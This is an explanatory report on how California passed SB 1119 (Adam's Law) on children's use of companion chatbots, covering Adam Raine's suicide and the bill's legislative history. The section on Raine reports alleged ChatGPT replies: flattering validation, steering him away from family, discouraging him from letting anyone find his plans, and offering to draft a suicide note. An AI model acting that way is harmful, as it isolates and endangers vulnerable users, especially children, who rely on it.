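# How California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) on children and companion chatbots was passed, and who backed it

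## What is SB 1119, and how does a bill become law in California?

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is a California law on the safety of children who use companion chatbots, which are AI systems that talk in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Senator Steve Padilla wrote it with Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, both fellow Democrats. Wicks chairs the Assembly's Appropriations Committee and Bauer-Kahan chairs its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both of which had to approve the bill. The Legislature passed it on August 31, 2026, the last day it could do so that session, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

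SB 1119 aims to make companion chatbot companies answerable for the safety of users under 18. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, build in protections (including time limits that only a parent can loosen) and eventually undergo outside audits. Public prosecutors can sue companies that fall short, and families can sue over some violations. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill authors' statement on its passage, describes the law as building on SB 243, a shorter 2025 law by Padilla. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027.

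### Which products and companies the law covers

SB 1119 takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, whose text appears on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 243*, 2025). A companion chatbot is an AI system that people address in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The two signs of that capability are anthropomorphic features, meaning traits that make the system seem human, and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

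The definition excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, technical assistance, productivity and similar work. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss little beyond the game, and stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

The word "capable" makes the definition depend on what a system can do, regardless of how a company markets it or what most people use it for. For example, a 16-year-old might ask ChatGPT for help with chemistry homework and, a few evenings later, tell it about a falling-out with a friend. ChatGPT can answer in the first person and in emotional language, and it can refer back to what the student wrote before. Its ability to help with chemistry does not exempt it, because the exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots whose sole purpose is productivity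 and similar work.

In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also concluded that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots. They cited the models' emotional language, memory of earlier chats and tendency to flatter, and added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT as able to "act like a friend". TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed the bill as it then stood, read the definition the same way and complained that the limits would apply to a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork.

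The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), written two weeks earlier, describes companion chatbots more narrowly, as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support and simulate friendship or romance. That fits products such as Replika, but the statute contains no marketing test, and the broader reading is closer to its words. Particular products can still be argued over, and an assistant with no memory and a flat, impersonal manner would have a better case for falling outside the definition.

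An operator is a person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), exempts colleges and universities, but not high schools, that offer a chatbot only for use in educational settings. It also exempts employers that offer one only to their own personnel.

Most of the duties in SB 1119 apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. A company that bars everyone under 18 does not have to carry out the risk assessments or build the protections for children. It must still determine its users' ages and publish how it does so, and it can be sued if it fails to.

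### From introduction to the floor

California's Legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, according to the California Energy Commission's guide to the process, and it works in two-year sessions. A bill starts in its main author's house, and the "SB" in SB 1119 stands for Senate Bill. When a bill is introduced, a clerk reads out its number, author and title, which counts as the first of three readings. No bill except the budget can then move for 30 days, according to *Legislative Process*, a guide from SACRS, an association of county retirement systems.

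Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, three days before the year's deadline for new bills. The bill was then a placeholder stating that the Legislature intended to pass legislation on chatbots and children's safety. An amendment on March 25 added its provisions.

Each house's Rules Committee assigns a bill to one or more policy committees, which specialize by subject. These committees hear witnesses, negotiate amendments and vote on whether to advance the bill. SB 1119 went to a privacy committee and a judiciary committee in each house.

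A bill that would cost the state money goes next to the Appropriations Committee, which officially considers the bill's cost, not its merits. Bills that reach a certain cost go on the committee's suspense file, a holding list. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold at $50,000 in any year from the General Fund, the state's main account, or $150,000 from special funds. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules* set it at $150,000 from any fund. These thresholds are low for a state of California's size, and a bill that gives a state agency continuing work will usually reach them.

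SB 1119 did so because of the work it gave the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) listed significant one-time costs for writing regulations and major annual costs for reporting on audits, both of which the bill required at the time.

The committee decides which bills to release shortly before a fixed deadline. In the Assembly, it does this at a vote-only hearing without testimony, which the bill's author doesn't have to attend. A bill still on the file when the deadline passes normally dies without a vote by the full house. SB 1119 spent three days on the Senate's file in May and eight on the Assembly's in August.

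A bill that leaves Appropriations goes to the floor, where the whole house debates and votes on it at third reading. It then goes through policy committees, Appropriations and a floor vote in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, as it usually does, the first house must hold a concurrence vote to accept or reject the changes. A rejection can lead to a conference committee drawn from both houses, but this rarely happens in California (Micheli, 2023, *How a Bill Becomes Law*).

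### The 72-hour rule and the governor's deadline

The state constitution generally requires the Legislature to pass its bills by August 31 in even-numbered years, according to the California Budget & Policy Center. Under Article IV, section 8, reproduced in CounselStack's *California Constitution*, legislators also may not pass a bill until its final wording has been in print and online for 72 hours. An exception is possible only if the governor states in writing that a state of emergency makes it necessary. Voters approved the 72-hour rule in 2016 through Proposition 54. According to the California Secretary of State's voter guide, the rule covers changes to a bill as well as the bill itself, so every amendment restarts the 72 hours, which limits what legislators can do in the final days before the deadline.

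SB 1119 was last amended shortly before it became too late to change the text. The California State Assembly's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026) gives August 21 as the last day for floor amendments, but the Legislature's own joint rules set that deadline, and legislators can suspend it. The Assembly did so on Friday, August 28, and amended the bill once more. Legislators did not have the same flexibility with the constitution's 72-hour rule. A text published after midnight that Friday would have had less than 72 hours before the session's deadline at midnight on Monday. After that, anyone who disliked the wording could ask members to vote no or the governor to veto the bill, but could not get the wording changed.

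On Monday the Assembly passed the bill 64 to 4. The Senate agreed unanimously to take it up at once, without waiting for it to appear on the printed agenda, and concurred 39 to 0.

The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. For most of the year he has 12 days to decide, but he has longer at the end of a session, when hundreds of bills arrive together. The deadline was September 30 for bills that passed before September 1, 2026 and were in his possession on or after that date. SB 1119 reached Newsom on September 9, and he signed it the next day. The Secretary of State then chaptered it, which means numbering it and filing it among the year's statutes, as Chapter 190.

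### How organizations take positions

Organizations that want to influence a bill send position letters to the committees that hear it, mostly through an online portal. The nonprofit news outlet CalMatters (2026) reported in March that the letters are public records but the Legislature does not post them. In February, Bauer-Kahan and a Republican colleague, Greg Wallis, had each introduced a bill that would require the Legislature to post them. Wallis told CalMatters he had not known the public lacked access.

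What anyone can read is the committee analysis, the paper that staff write for each hearing. It explains the bill, summarizes the arguments and usually ends with a list of organizations for and against. Some organizations take a conditional position. "Support if amended" and "oppose unless amended" both tie the organization's stance to stated changes, and committees do not agree on how to record them:

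- One Senate committee's rules, in the California State Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, keep conditional positions off its lists altogether.
- The Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee's *Letter Policy* counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition and does not accept "support if amended" letters.
- The Assembly's privacy committee gave "oppose unless amended" a heading of its own in its July analysis of SB 1119.

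That July analysis shows how rough these lists can be. Staff discussed four organizations that would support the bill if it were amended, including a teachers' union and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, but left all four off the list at the end. They also described the California Catholic Conference as a supporter but didn't list it. They recorded the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, as opposed "unless amended" in one place and opposed outright in the other.

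Organizations listed as opponents of a bill may object to it for different reasons. A Senate analysis from April, available in CalMatters' bill database, lists both the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents. The Institute thought the bill was too weak, while the Chamber thought parts of it were too vague and too broad.

A committee's list of positions on a bill records who sent that committee a valid letter in time, so it can be much shorter than a campaign's own count of its backers. The California State Assembly's *Position Letters*, which gives one Assembly committee's rules, calls for a signed letter on letterhead five business days before the hearing and an updated letter as the bill changes. The Senate Human Services Committee wants every organization's logo and signature on a joint letter, and warns that it may record it as a single letter.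 The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) lists no positions.

Many California bills also have a sponsor, an outside organization that proposes the bill and campaigns for it. SB 1119 had no sponsor, and the Senate floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, lists its source as "Author".

### The bill's main steps

The dates below follow the Legislature's record of actions, as reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* through the Assembly's final vote and on GovBuddy from then until the signature. GovBuddy's summary wrongly dates the chaptering to August 28, before either house had taken its final vote. The action history on the same page and the CalMatters database both give the correct date, September 10.

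The table leaves out AB 2023, which Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried through the Assembly and which had largely the same content as SB 1119. The Legislature considered both bills until August 30, when the Senate set AB 2023 aside at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023*.

| Date (2026) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | Padilla introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| March 25 | Amendments replace the placeholder with full provisions | |
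| April 20 | Senate privacy committee approves | 7–0 |
| April 21 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves, with amendments | 13–0 |
| May 11 | Senate Appropriations Committee places the bill on its suspense file | 7–0 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee releases it | 6–0 |
| May 19 | Senate passes the bill | 39–0 |
| June 16 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves | 10–1 |
| July 1 | Assembly privacy committee approves | 12–2 |
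| August 5 | Assembly Appropriations Committee places the bill on its suspense file | |
| August 13 | Assembly Appropriations Committee releases it | 11–1 |
| August 17 | Assembly amends the bill on the floor | |
| August 28 | Assembly suspends the amendment deadline and amends the bill for the last time | |
| August 31 | Assembly passes the bill | 64–4 |
| August 31 | Senate concurs in the Assembly's amendments | 39–0 |
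| September 9 | The bill goes to the governor | |
| September 10 | Newsom signs; the Secretary of State chapters it as Chapter 190 | |

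## Who was Adam Raine, and why does the law carry his name?

Adam Raine was a high school student from Rancho Santa Margarita, in Orange County, California. He was the third of Matthew and Maria Raine's four children. He read a lot, played basketball, had recently taken up jiu-jitsu and Muay Thai, and was thinking about medical school. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16.

Most of what the public knows about Adam's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI that August. Both sides accept that he used ChatGPT for months and discussed suicide with it. His parents' lawyers quote many of the messages. OpenAI has publicly objected that the excerpts are selective and lack context, which is different from calling them inaccurate. His parents' claims about how the messages affected Adam, and why OpenAI designed ChatGPT as it did, are still allegations.

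### From homework to confiding

According to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. In October he used it to study California's rules for teenage drivers. He also asked which universities were hard to get into and whether he could become a doctor with a biochemistry degree.

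In late fall, Raine began writing to ChatGPT about his feelings. He said he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and asked why. The chatbot explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore what he was feeling. When he wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing, it replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to keep talking. He later wrote that he saw life as meaningless. ChatGPT related this to absurdism and nihilism and asked what still mattered to him, and he said his family.

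Individually, these replies are not obviously harmful, and a sympathetic friend might have written some of them. The lawyers object that ChatGPT acted as a therapist and kept Adam talking without directing him to a real one. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help many times over the whole chat history.

### What the family alleges about his suicidal statements

According to the lawsuit, Adam later began writing to ChatGPT about suicide. When he said he found the possibility calming, it replied that many people with anxiety took comfort in such thoughts. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend.

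The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT was giving Adam information about suicide methods by January 2025. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and the lawyers say ChatGPT recognized a medical emergency but continued the conversation. Adam also wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to. That reply is probably the family's best evidence for the claim that the chatbot came between Adam and people who could have helped him. Five days before his death, he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that this did not oblige him to stay alive, and offered to draft a suicide note.

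The lawyers attribute these replies to design choices in GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched in May 2024. They list its memory of personal details, human-like manner, sycophancy (flattering users and validating what they say), tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They allege that OpenAI meant these features to make users dependent.

The lawyers also point to two changes in OpenAI's written rules for its models. They write that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it was set to refuse questions about self-harm outright. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users who asked such questions "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood", and not to change the subject or quit the conversation. OpenAI also instructed the model not to encourage self-harm, and the lawyers argue that it could not reliably follow both instructions.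 In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care in risky situations.

By the lawyers' count, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits their theory that the February change made things worse, but a teenager whose condition was deteriorating might have written far more under the old rules too, so the figures can't show how much the change contributed. The lawyers also claim that the motive for the rules was to keep people using the product, which is much harder to establish than the rules' wording.

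According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

The Raines filed the original *Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They are suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. Both versions of the complaint make the same seven claims:

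- Two are for strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. One concerns ChatGPT's design and the other a failure to warn.
- Two are for negligence, on the same two grounds.
- One is under California's unfair competition law.
- One is for wrongful death.
- One is a survival action, which lets the parents pursue claims that Adam could have brought himself.

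They want damages and a court order that would make OpenAI adopt safeguards for minors.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told reporters that it was "deeply saddened" by Adam's death (Fortune, 2025) and was developing tools to better detect emotional distress. On the day of the lawsuit, it also published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

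OpenAI announced parental controls in early September and introduced them that month. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, control the rules for how ChatGPT behaved toward the teenager, and switch off features such as memory and chat history. They would also get a notification when the system detected acute distress. These controls depend on a parent linking the accounts, whereas under SB 1119, memory across conversations is off for children until a parent turns it on.

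OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. Its main factual claim was that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as summarized in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

OpenAI argued that Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. In excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI relies on its terms of use, which prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and warned users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also called the use unforeseeable. That claim looks hard to sustain if the family's lawyers are right about OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, because a company that writes instructions for conversations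 about suicide evidently expects some users to have them. The rest of the defense doesn't depend on foreseeability.

OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) the same day. In it, the company expressed sympathy for the family, said its court filing included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", and said it had submitted the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. In December, OpenAI added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, disputed the company's version of events. According to The Decoder, he and the family accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

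Lawmakers who supported SB 1119 said, citing court filings, that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count and OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals could both be right. Some replies may be included in both, since a reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. But 100 referrals would not cancel out a reply that discouraged Adam from letting someone find out. A court would have to look beyond the totals to what ChatGPT wrote at particular moments, and in what order.

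### Where the lawsuit stands

The Raines' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represent other people suing OpenAI, asked for eight ChatGPT cases, including the Raines', to be handled together by judges. Four more cases joined before the decision. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, although the Tech Justice Law Project had helped bring his family's suit.

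Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order does not give the family's reasons for objecting, but it delayed their case by pausing all 12 cases until a coordination judge could take over. The pause barred new motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints. Later that month, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts emerged in court.

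By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

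A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so product liability law does not apply. If the court agrees, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims and have to rely more on negligence, which requires proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, they would still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect contributed to Adam's death.

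### The parents' part in the legislation

On October 6, 2025, weeks after suing, the Raines asked Governor Newsom to sign AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. "Adam was just 16 when he died," they wrote. They said they should have been spending the fall getting him ready for his junior year and his driver's license.

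Another 153 parents who had lost children made a similar appeal that day, according to *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025) by Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor and a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Most of the parents linked the deaths to social media, AI or both, and they also wanted Newsom to sign a bill requiring warning labels on social media.

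A week later Newsom signed Padilla's SB 243, and he then vetoed AB 1064. In *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*, Wolffe reported for *The Sacramento Bee* that SB 243 was not the chatbot bill that the Raines and other advocates had been urging Newsom to approve. The law required chatbots to refer users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had already done that for Adam more than 100 times, so his parents understandably wanted a law that went further.

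Maria Raine went to Sacramento in April 2026, the week SB 1119 passed its first two committees. She appeared at a press conference with the bill's authors and testified at a hearing on SB 1119 and its twin, AB 2023. *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, the legislators' joint announcement from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, made Adam's case central to the argument for the bills. Bauer-Kahan called what happened to him "not an edge case" but a warning, almost the same words the family's lawyers had used in their complaint.

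The announcement also presented the family's allegations as fact, stating that ChatGPT had encouraged and coached Adam to end his life. In July, Assembly privacy committee staff wrote instead that ChatGPT had "allegedly" done these things. When the bill passed, its authors again stated the allegations as fact.

The July analysis given to lawmakers also named two other teenagers who died by suicide. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with distinct personas. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbots manipulated her and encouraged her to isolate herself. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had formed an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot before he died, StateScoop reported. The analysis mentioned him in connection with the lawsuits that preceded Character.AI's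 ban on users under 18.

The law could have carried any of these names. The law's authors have explained whom it honors but not why they chose Adam over the others. He was a Californian, though, and his parents had campaigned in the state for almost a year. His case also involved a general assistant that he had started using for homework, so it illustrated why the authors did not want to limit the law to products sold as companions.

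When the bill passed on August 31, Matthew and Maria Raine thanked its three authors in a statement that the California State Senate published. They said companies had released companion chatbots to children "with vastly inadequate protections" and called Adam's Law "a serious and much needed step forward". They did not mention OpenAI, which had come to support the bill.

### When the bill became Adam's Law

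The bill got its name late. The legislators' April announcement refers to the bills only by number, even though it discusses Adam at length. The July analysis describes each provision of the June 25 version and lists no title, although staff could have left out such a minor detail.

The bill's authors were using the name "Adam's Law" in public by August 31, when they announced that the bill had passed. The name is in the version Newsom signed, so it must have been in the bill by the final amendment on August 28. The authors most likely added it in one of the August amendments. It is unclear who first suggested it.

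"Adam's Law" is an official name, not just a campaign label. Section 21810 of the Business and Professions Code, in the text on GovBuddy, reads: "This chapter shall be known as 'Adam's Law.'" The section doesn't give a surname or explain who Adam was. The bill's authors explained that in their August 31 announcement. Officially, the name covers only the new chapter on children's safety that SB 1119 added to the code. The bill also amended part of SB 243, which is elsewhere in the code, and lawmakers use "Adam's Law" for the whole bill.

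Several rules in the chapter closely match what the Raines allege. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from sharing safety concerns with a suitable adult. The bill's authors trace the list of prohibited behavior partly to AB 1064, which was already before the Legislature when the Raines sued, so the similarity doesn't show that legislators based these rules on the lawsuit.

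If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, the law also requires it to notify a parent where practicable and to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

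## Why did California take up a second chatbot law within a year?

When Padilla introduced SB 1119, California already had a companion chatbot law, SB 243, which Newsom had signed on October 13, 2025. The same day, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, and promised to work with legislators on another one in 2026. AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, proposed a ballot initiative without waiting for that bill. OpenAI proposed a rival initiative, and the two organizations merged their proposals in January 2026. The joint initiative never reached the voters, but much of it ended up in SB 1119.

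### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 deals mostly with warnings and procedures. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk with users unless they have a protocol to keep it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include crisis-line referrals, and operators must publish it. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

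When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI system. By default, they must repeat this reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. In his veto message for AB 1064, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Newsom wrote that SB 243 would prevent chatbots from producing "sexually explicit material". The statute is narrower because, as worded, it does not cover written sexual role-play unless the chatbot directly tells the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

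SB 243 also doesn't require operators to find out how old their users are. Newsom signed a partial remedy, AB 1043 by Wicks, in the same package of bills, which his office described in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). From 2027, AB 1043 requires devices and app stores to send apps a signal giving the user's age bracket without identifying the user.

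People injured by an operator's violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Early versions of the bill also required outside audits, but TechNet told the Assembly privacy committee that legislators removed them after the industry explained the costs and the risk to confidential information.

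SB 243 does not prohibit a chatbot from flattering a child, encouraging emotional dependence or talking the child out of confiding in a parent. AB 1064 would have covered some of this.

### Why AB 1064 was stricter

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
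- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from getting help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- excessive sycophancy, which the bill defined as putting validation of the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the other five safeguards

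Under SB 243, a company that has a sound protocol and gives the right notices can comply with the law even if its chatbot sometimes fails. AB 1064 would have made it illegal to offer children a chatbot that could foreseeably fail, whether or not any child had come to harm. Developers of language models would have had great difficulty meeting that standard, because they can make harmful replies rarer but can't rule them out. After one conversation had gone badly wrong, a company would also have struggled to argue that it could not foresee another.

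Industry groups therefore called the bill a ban. A coalition under the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that a general-purpose model could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18. One of its examples was a chatbot giving ordinary weight-loss tips to a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. Critics also objected that the bill would make companies and regulators decide what is true. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported this as a complaint that chatbots would have to be factually accurate. That overstates the rule, which was aimed at chatbots that put flattery before accuracy and would not have covered simple factual errors.

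The coalition had a good argument about the standard, but companies could have complied without banning minors. AB 1064 defined companion chatbots more narrowly than SB 243 does, covering only systems that remembered personal details, asked unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and kept up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could apparently have switched off one of those features for minors and still offered them homework help. Legislative staff believed that the version of ChatGPT Adam Raine used met the definition, so OpenAI would have had to change its product for teenagers or keep them out.

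On September 19, CCIA (2025) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill, citing vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards". Newsom adopted their main argument in his message, writing that the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He thought teenagers had to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, and that the state could not prepare them for a future full of AI by keeping them away from it.

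Newsom called the behavior that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" and promised to build on SB 243 and "develop a bill next year" that would let young people use AI safely. That ruled out anything resembling a ban, but four days later Axios reported that it was still unclear what changes would satisfy him and that his office had not answered its questions.

AB 1064's supporters blamed the industry for the bill's failure. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media described a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Its founder and chief executive, James Steyer, said in a statement published by Bauer-Kahan's office that he would keep working to get the bill signed in the coming year. Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of siding with Big Tech over bereaved families.

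### Two rival ballot initiatives

Steyer could also bypass the governor, because in California anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to the voters. An ordinary statute needed 546,651 signatures, or 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, to get on the November 2026 ballot.

Most California ballot initiatives fail. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians have submitted 2,152 initiatives since the process began in 1911. Only 19 percent collected enough signatures, and voters approved 35 percent of those that reached the ballot. But an initiative can be useful to its backers without a vote. About a decade ago, the Legislature began allowing backers to withdraw an initiative before the election, so they can offer to drop it in return for a bill they like.

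On October 22, nine days after the veto, Common Sense Media filed the California Kids AI Safety Act, a ballot initiative that went further than AB 1064. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes four risk tiers for AI products that children use, mandatory audits and a right for injured minors to sue. The initiative would have barred companies from distributing products that posed an "unacceptable risk" to children, including certain companion chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products. Prohibits Smartphones in Schools* (2025). It also covered smartphones in schools.

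OpenAI filed its own initiative on December 5. It largely repeated SB 243, which was already law. CalMatters reported that each of the rival measures included a provision that whichever got more votes would prevail. OpenAI's milder proposal could therefore have defeated Common Sense Media's even if voters approved both.

The initiative would also have made SB 243 harder to change, because legislators can't freely amend a law that voters have passed. Padilla called it "cynically designed to hijack my legislation", as Wolffe reported in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*. OpenAI gave a different reason for the initiative in its filing, accusing opponents of AI of trying to block SB 243 before it could take effect.

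### The merger

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they were replacing both proposals with one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The partnership was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had worked against AB 1064, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reports.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that AI companies needed that trust for their "societal license" to operate. Steyer said that polls showed overwhelming support for stronger protections and that he would use whatever strategy got them into law. In the joint announcement by Common Sense Media (2026), he said he did not want to "confuse voters with competing measures". The organization said it would accept either "quick action in the legislature" or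 a vote in November.

Who wrote the merged initiative later became a point of contention. Common Sense Media said that it had. The lawyers, however, submitted the text of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) as an amendment to the initiative OpenAI had filed in December. It would have required AI companies to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings when they could not determine an age
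- assess the risks to children every year, reduce them and publish a child safety policy
- maintain a protocol for crises and, by default, alert parents with linked accounts to a material risk of severe harm
- take reasonable measures against claims to be human, emotional dependence and sexual role-play
- give parents control over memory, time limits and the use of a child's data for training
- stop targeting ads at children, and sell or share their data only with a parent's consent
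- pay for annual independent audits and send the results to the Attorney General

CalMatters reported that Common Sense Media gave up several parts of its proposal in the merged version: the school smartphone ban, a rule that would have kept minors off chatbots capable of erotic talk, and the right of injured children to sue under the measure.

Bauer-Kahan welcomed the agreement but said the Legislature still had a responsibility to protect children. Padilla, who had condemned OpenAI's first proposal a month earlier, called the merger an important milestone. He still wanted lawmakers to handle the issue in public hearings, and he warned against putting the rules in the state constitution.

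The measure's filed text changed only ordinary law, and the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels it an "initiative statute". CalMatters described it instead as a constitutional amendment, which would have required 874,641 signatures. Padilla was right that the measure would have been hard to revise, because legislators could have amended it only by a two-thirds vote and in ways consistent with the law, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

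### The loopholes critics found

In a February 4 letter published by Common Cause (2026), eight groups sent their objections to the chairs of the four policy committees that would later hear SB 1119. The signers were the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), Tech Oversight California, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Transparency Coalition, Children Now, Kapor Center Advocacy, Protect Young Eyes and the Children's Advocacy Institute.

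Their first objection was to the definition of "severe harm", on which the risk assessments and parental alerts depended. It covered only significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company would not have had to assess whether its chatbot made children depressed or isolated, unless physical injury was a foreseeable result. The initiative had separate rules on emotional dependence, but they appeared in a list of statements that could lead a child to think the chatbot was human. A company might therefore have argued that a chatbot could encourage dependence as long as it kept saying it was a machine.

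The groups' objections to enforcement were probably the most serious:

- Only the Attorney General could have enforced the measure. Penalties were limited to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct, and the groups said they applied only to procedural violations.
- Children and parents could not have sued under it. SB 243 already let injured people sue, and the initiative would have rewritten the chapter of state law that contained this right, so families would apparently have lost it.
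- The measure appeared to bar class actions over harm that AI caused to children, even when the claims rested on other laws.
- Nobody could have used a breach of the measure as the basis for a claim under California's unfair competition law.

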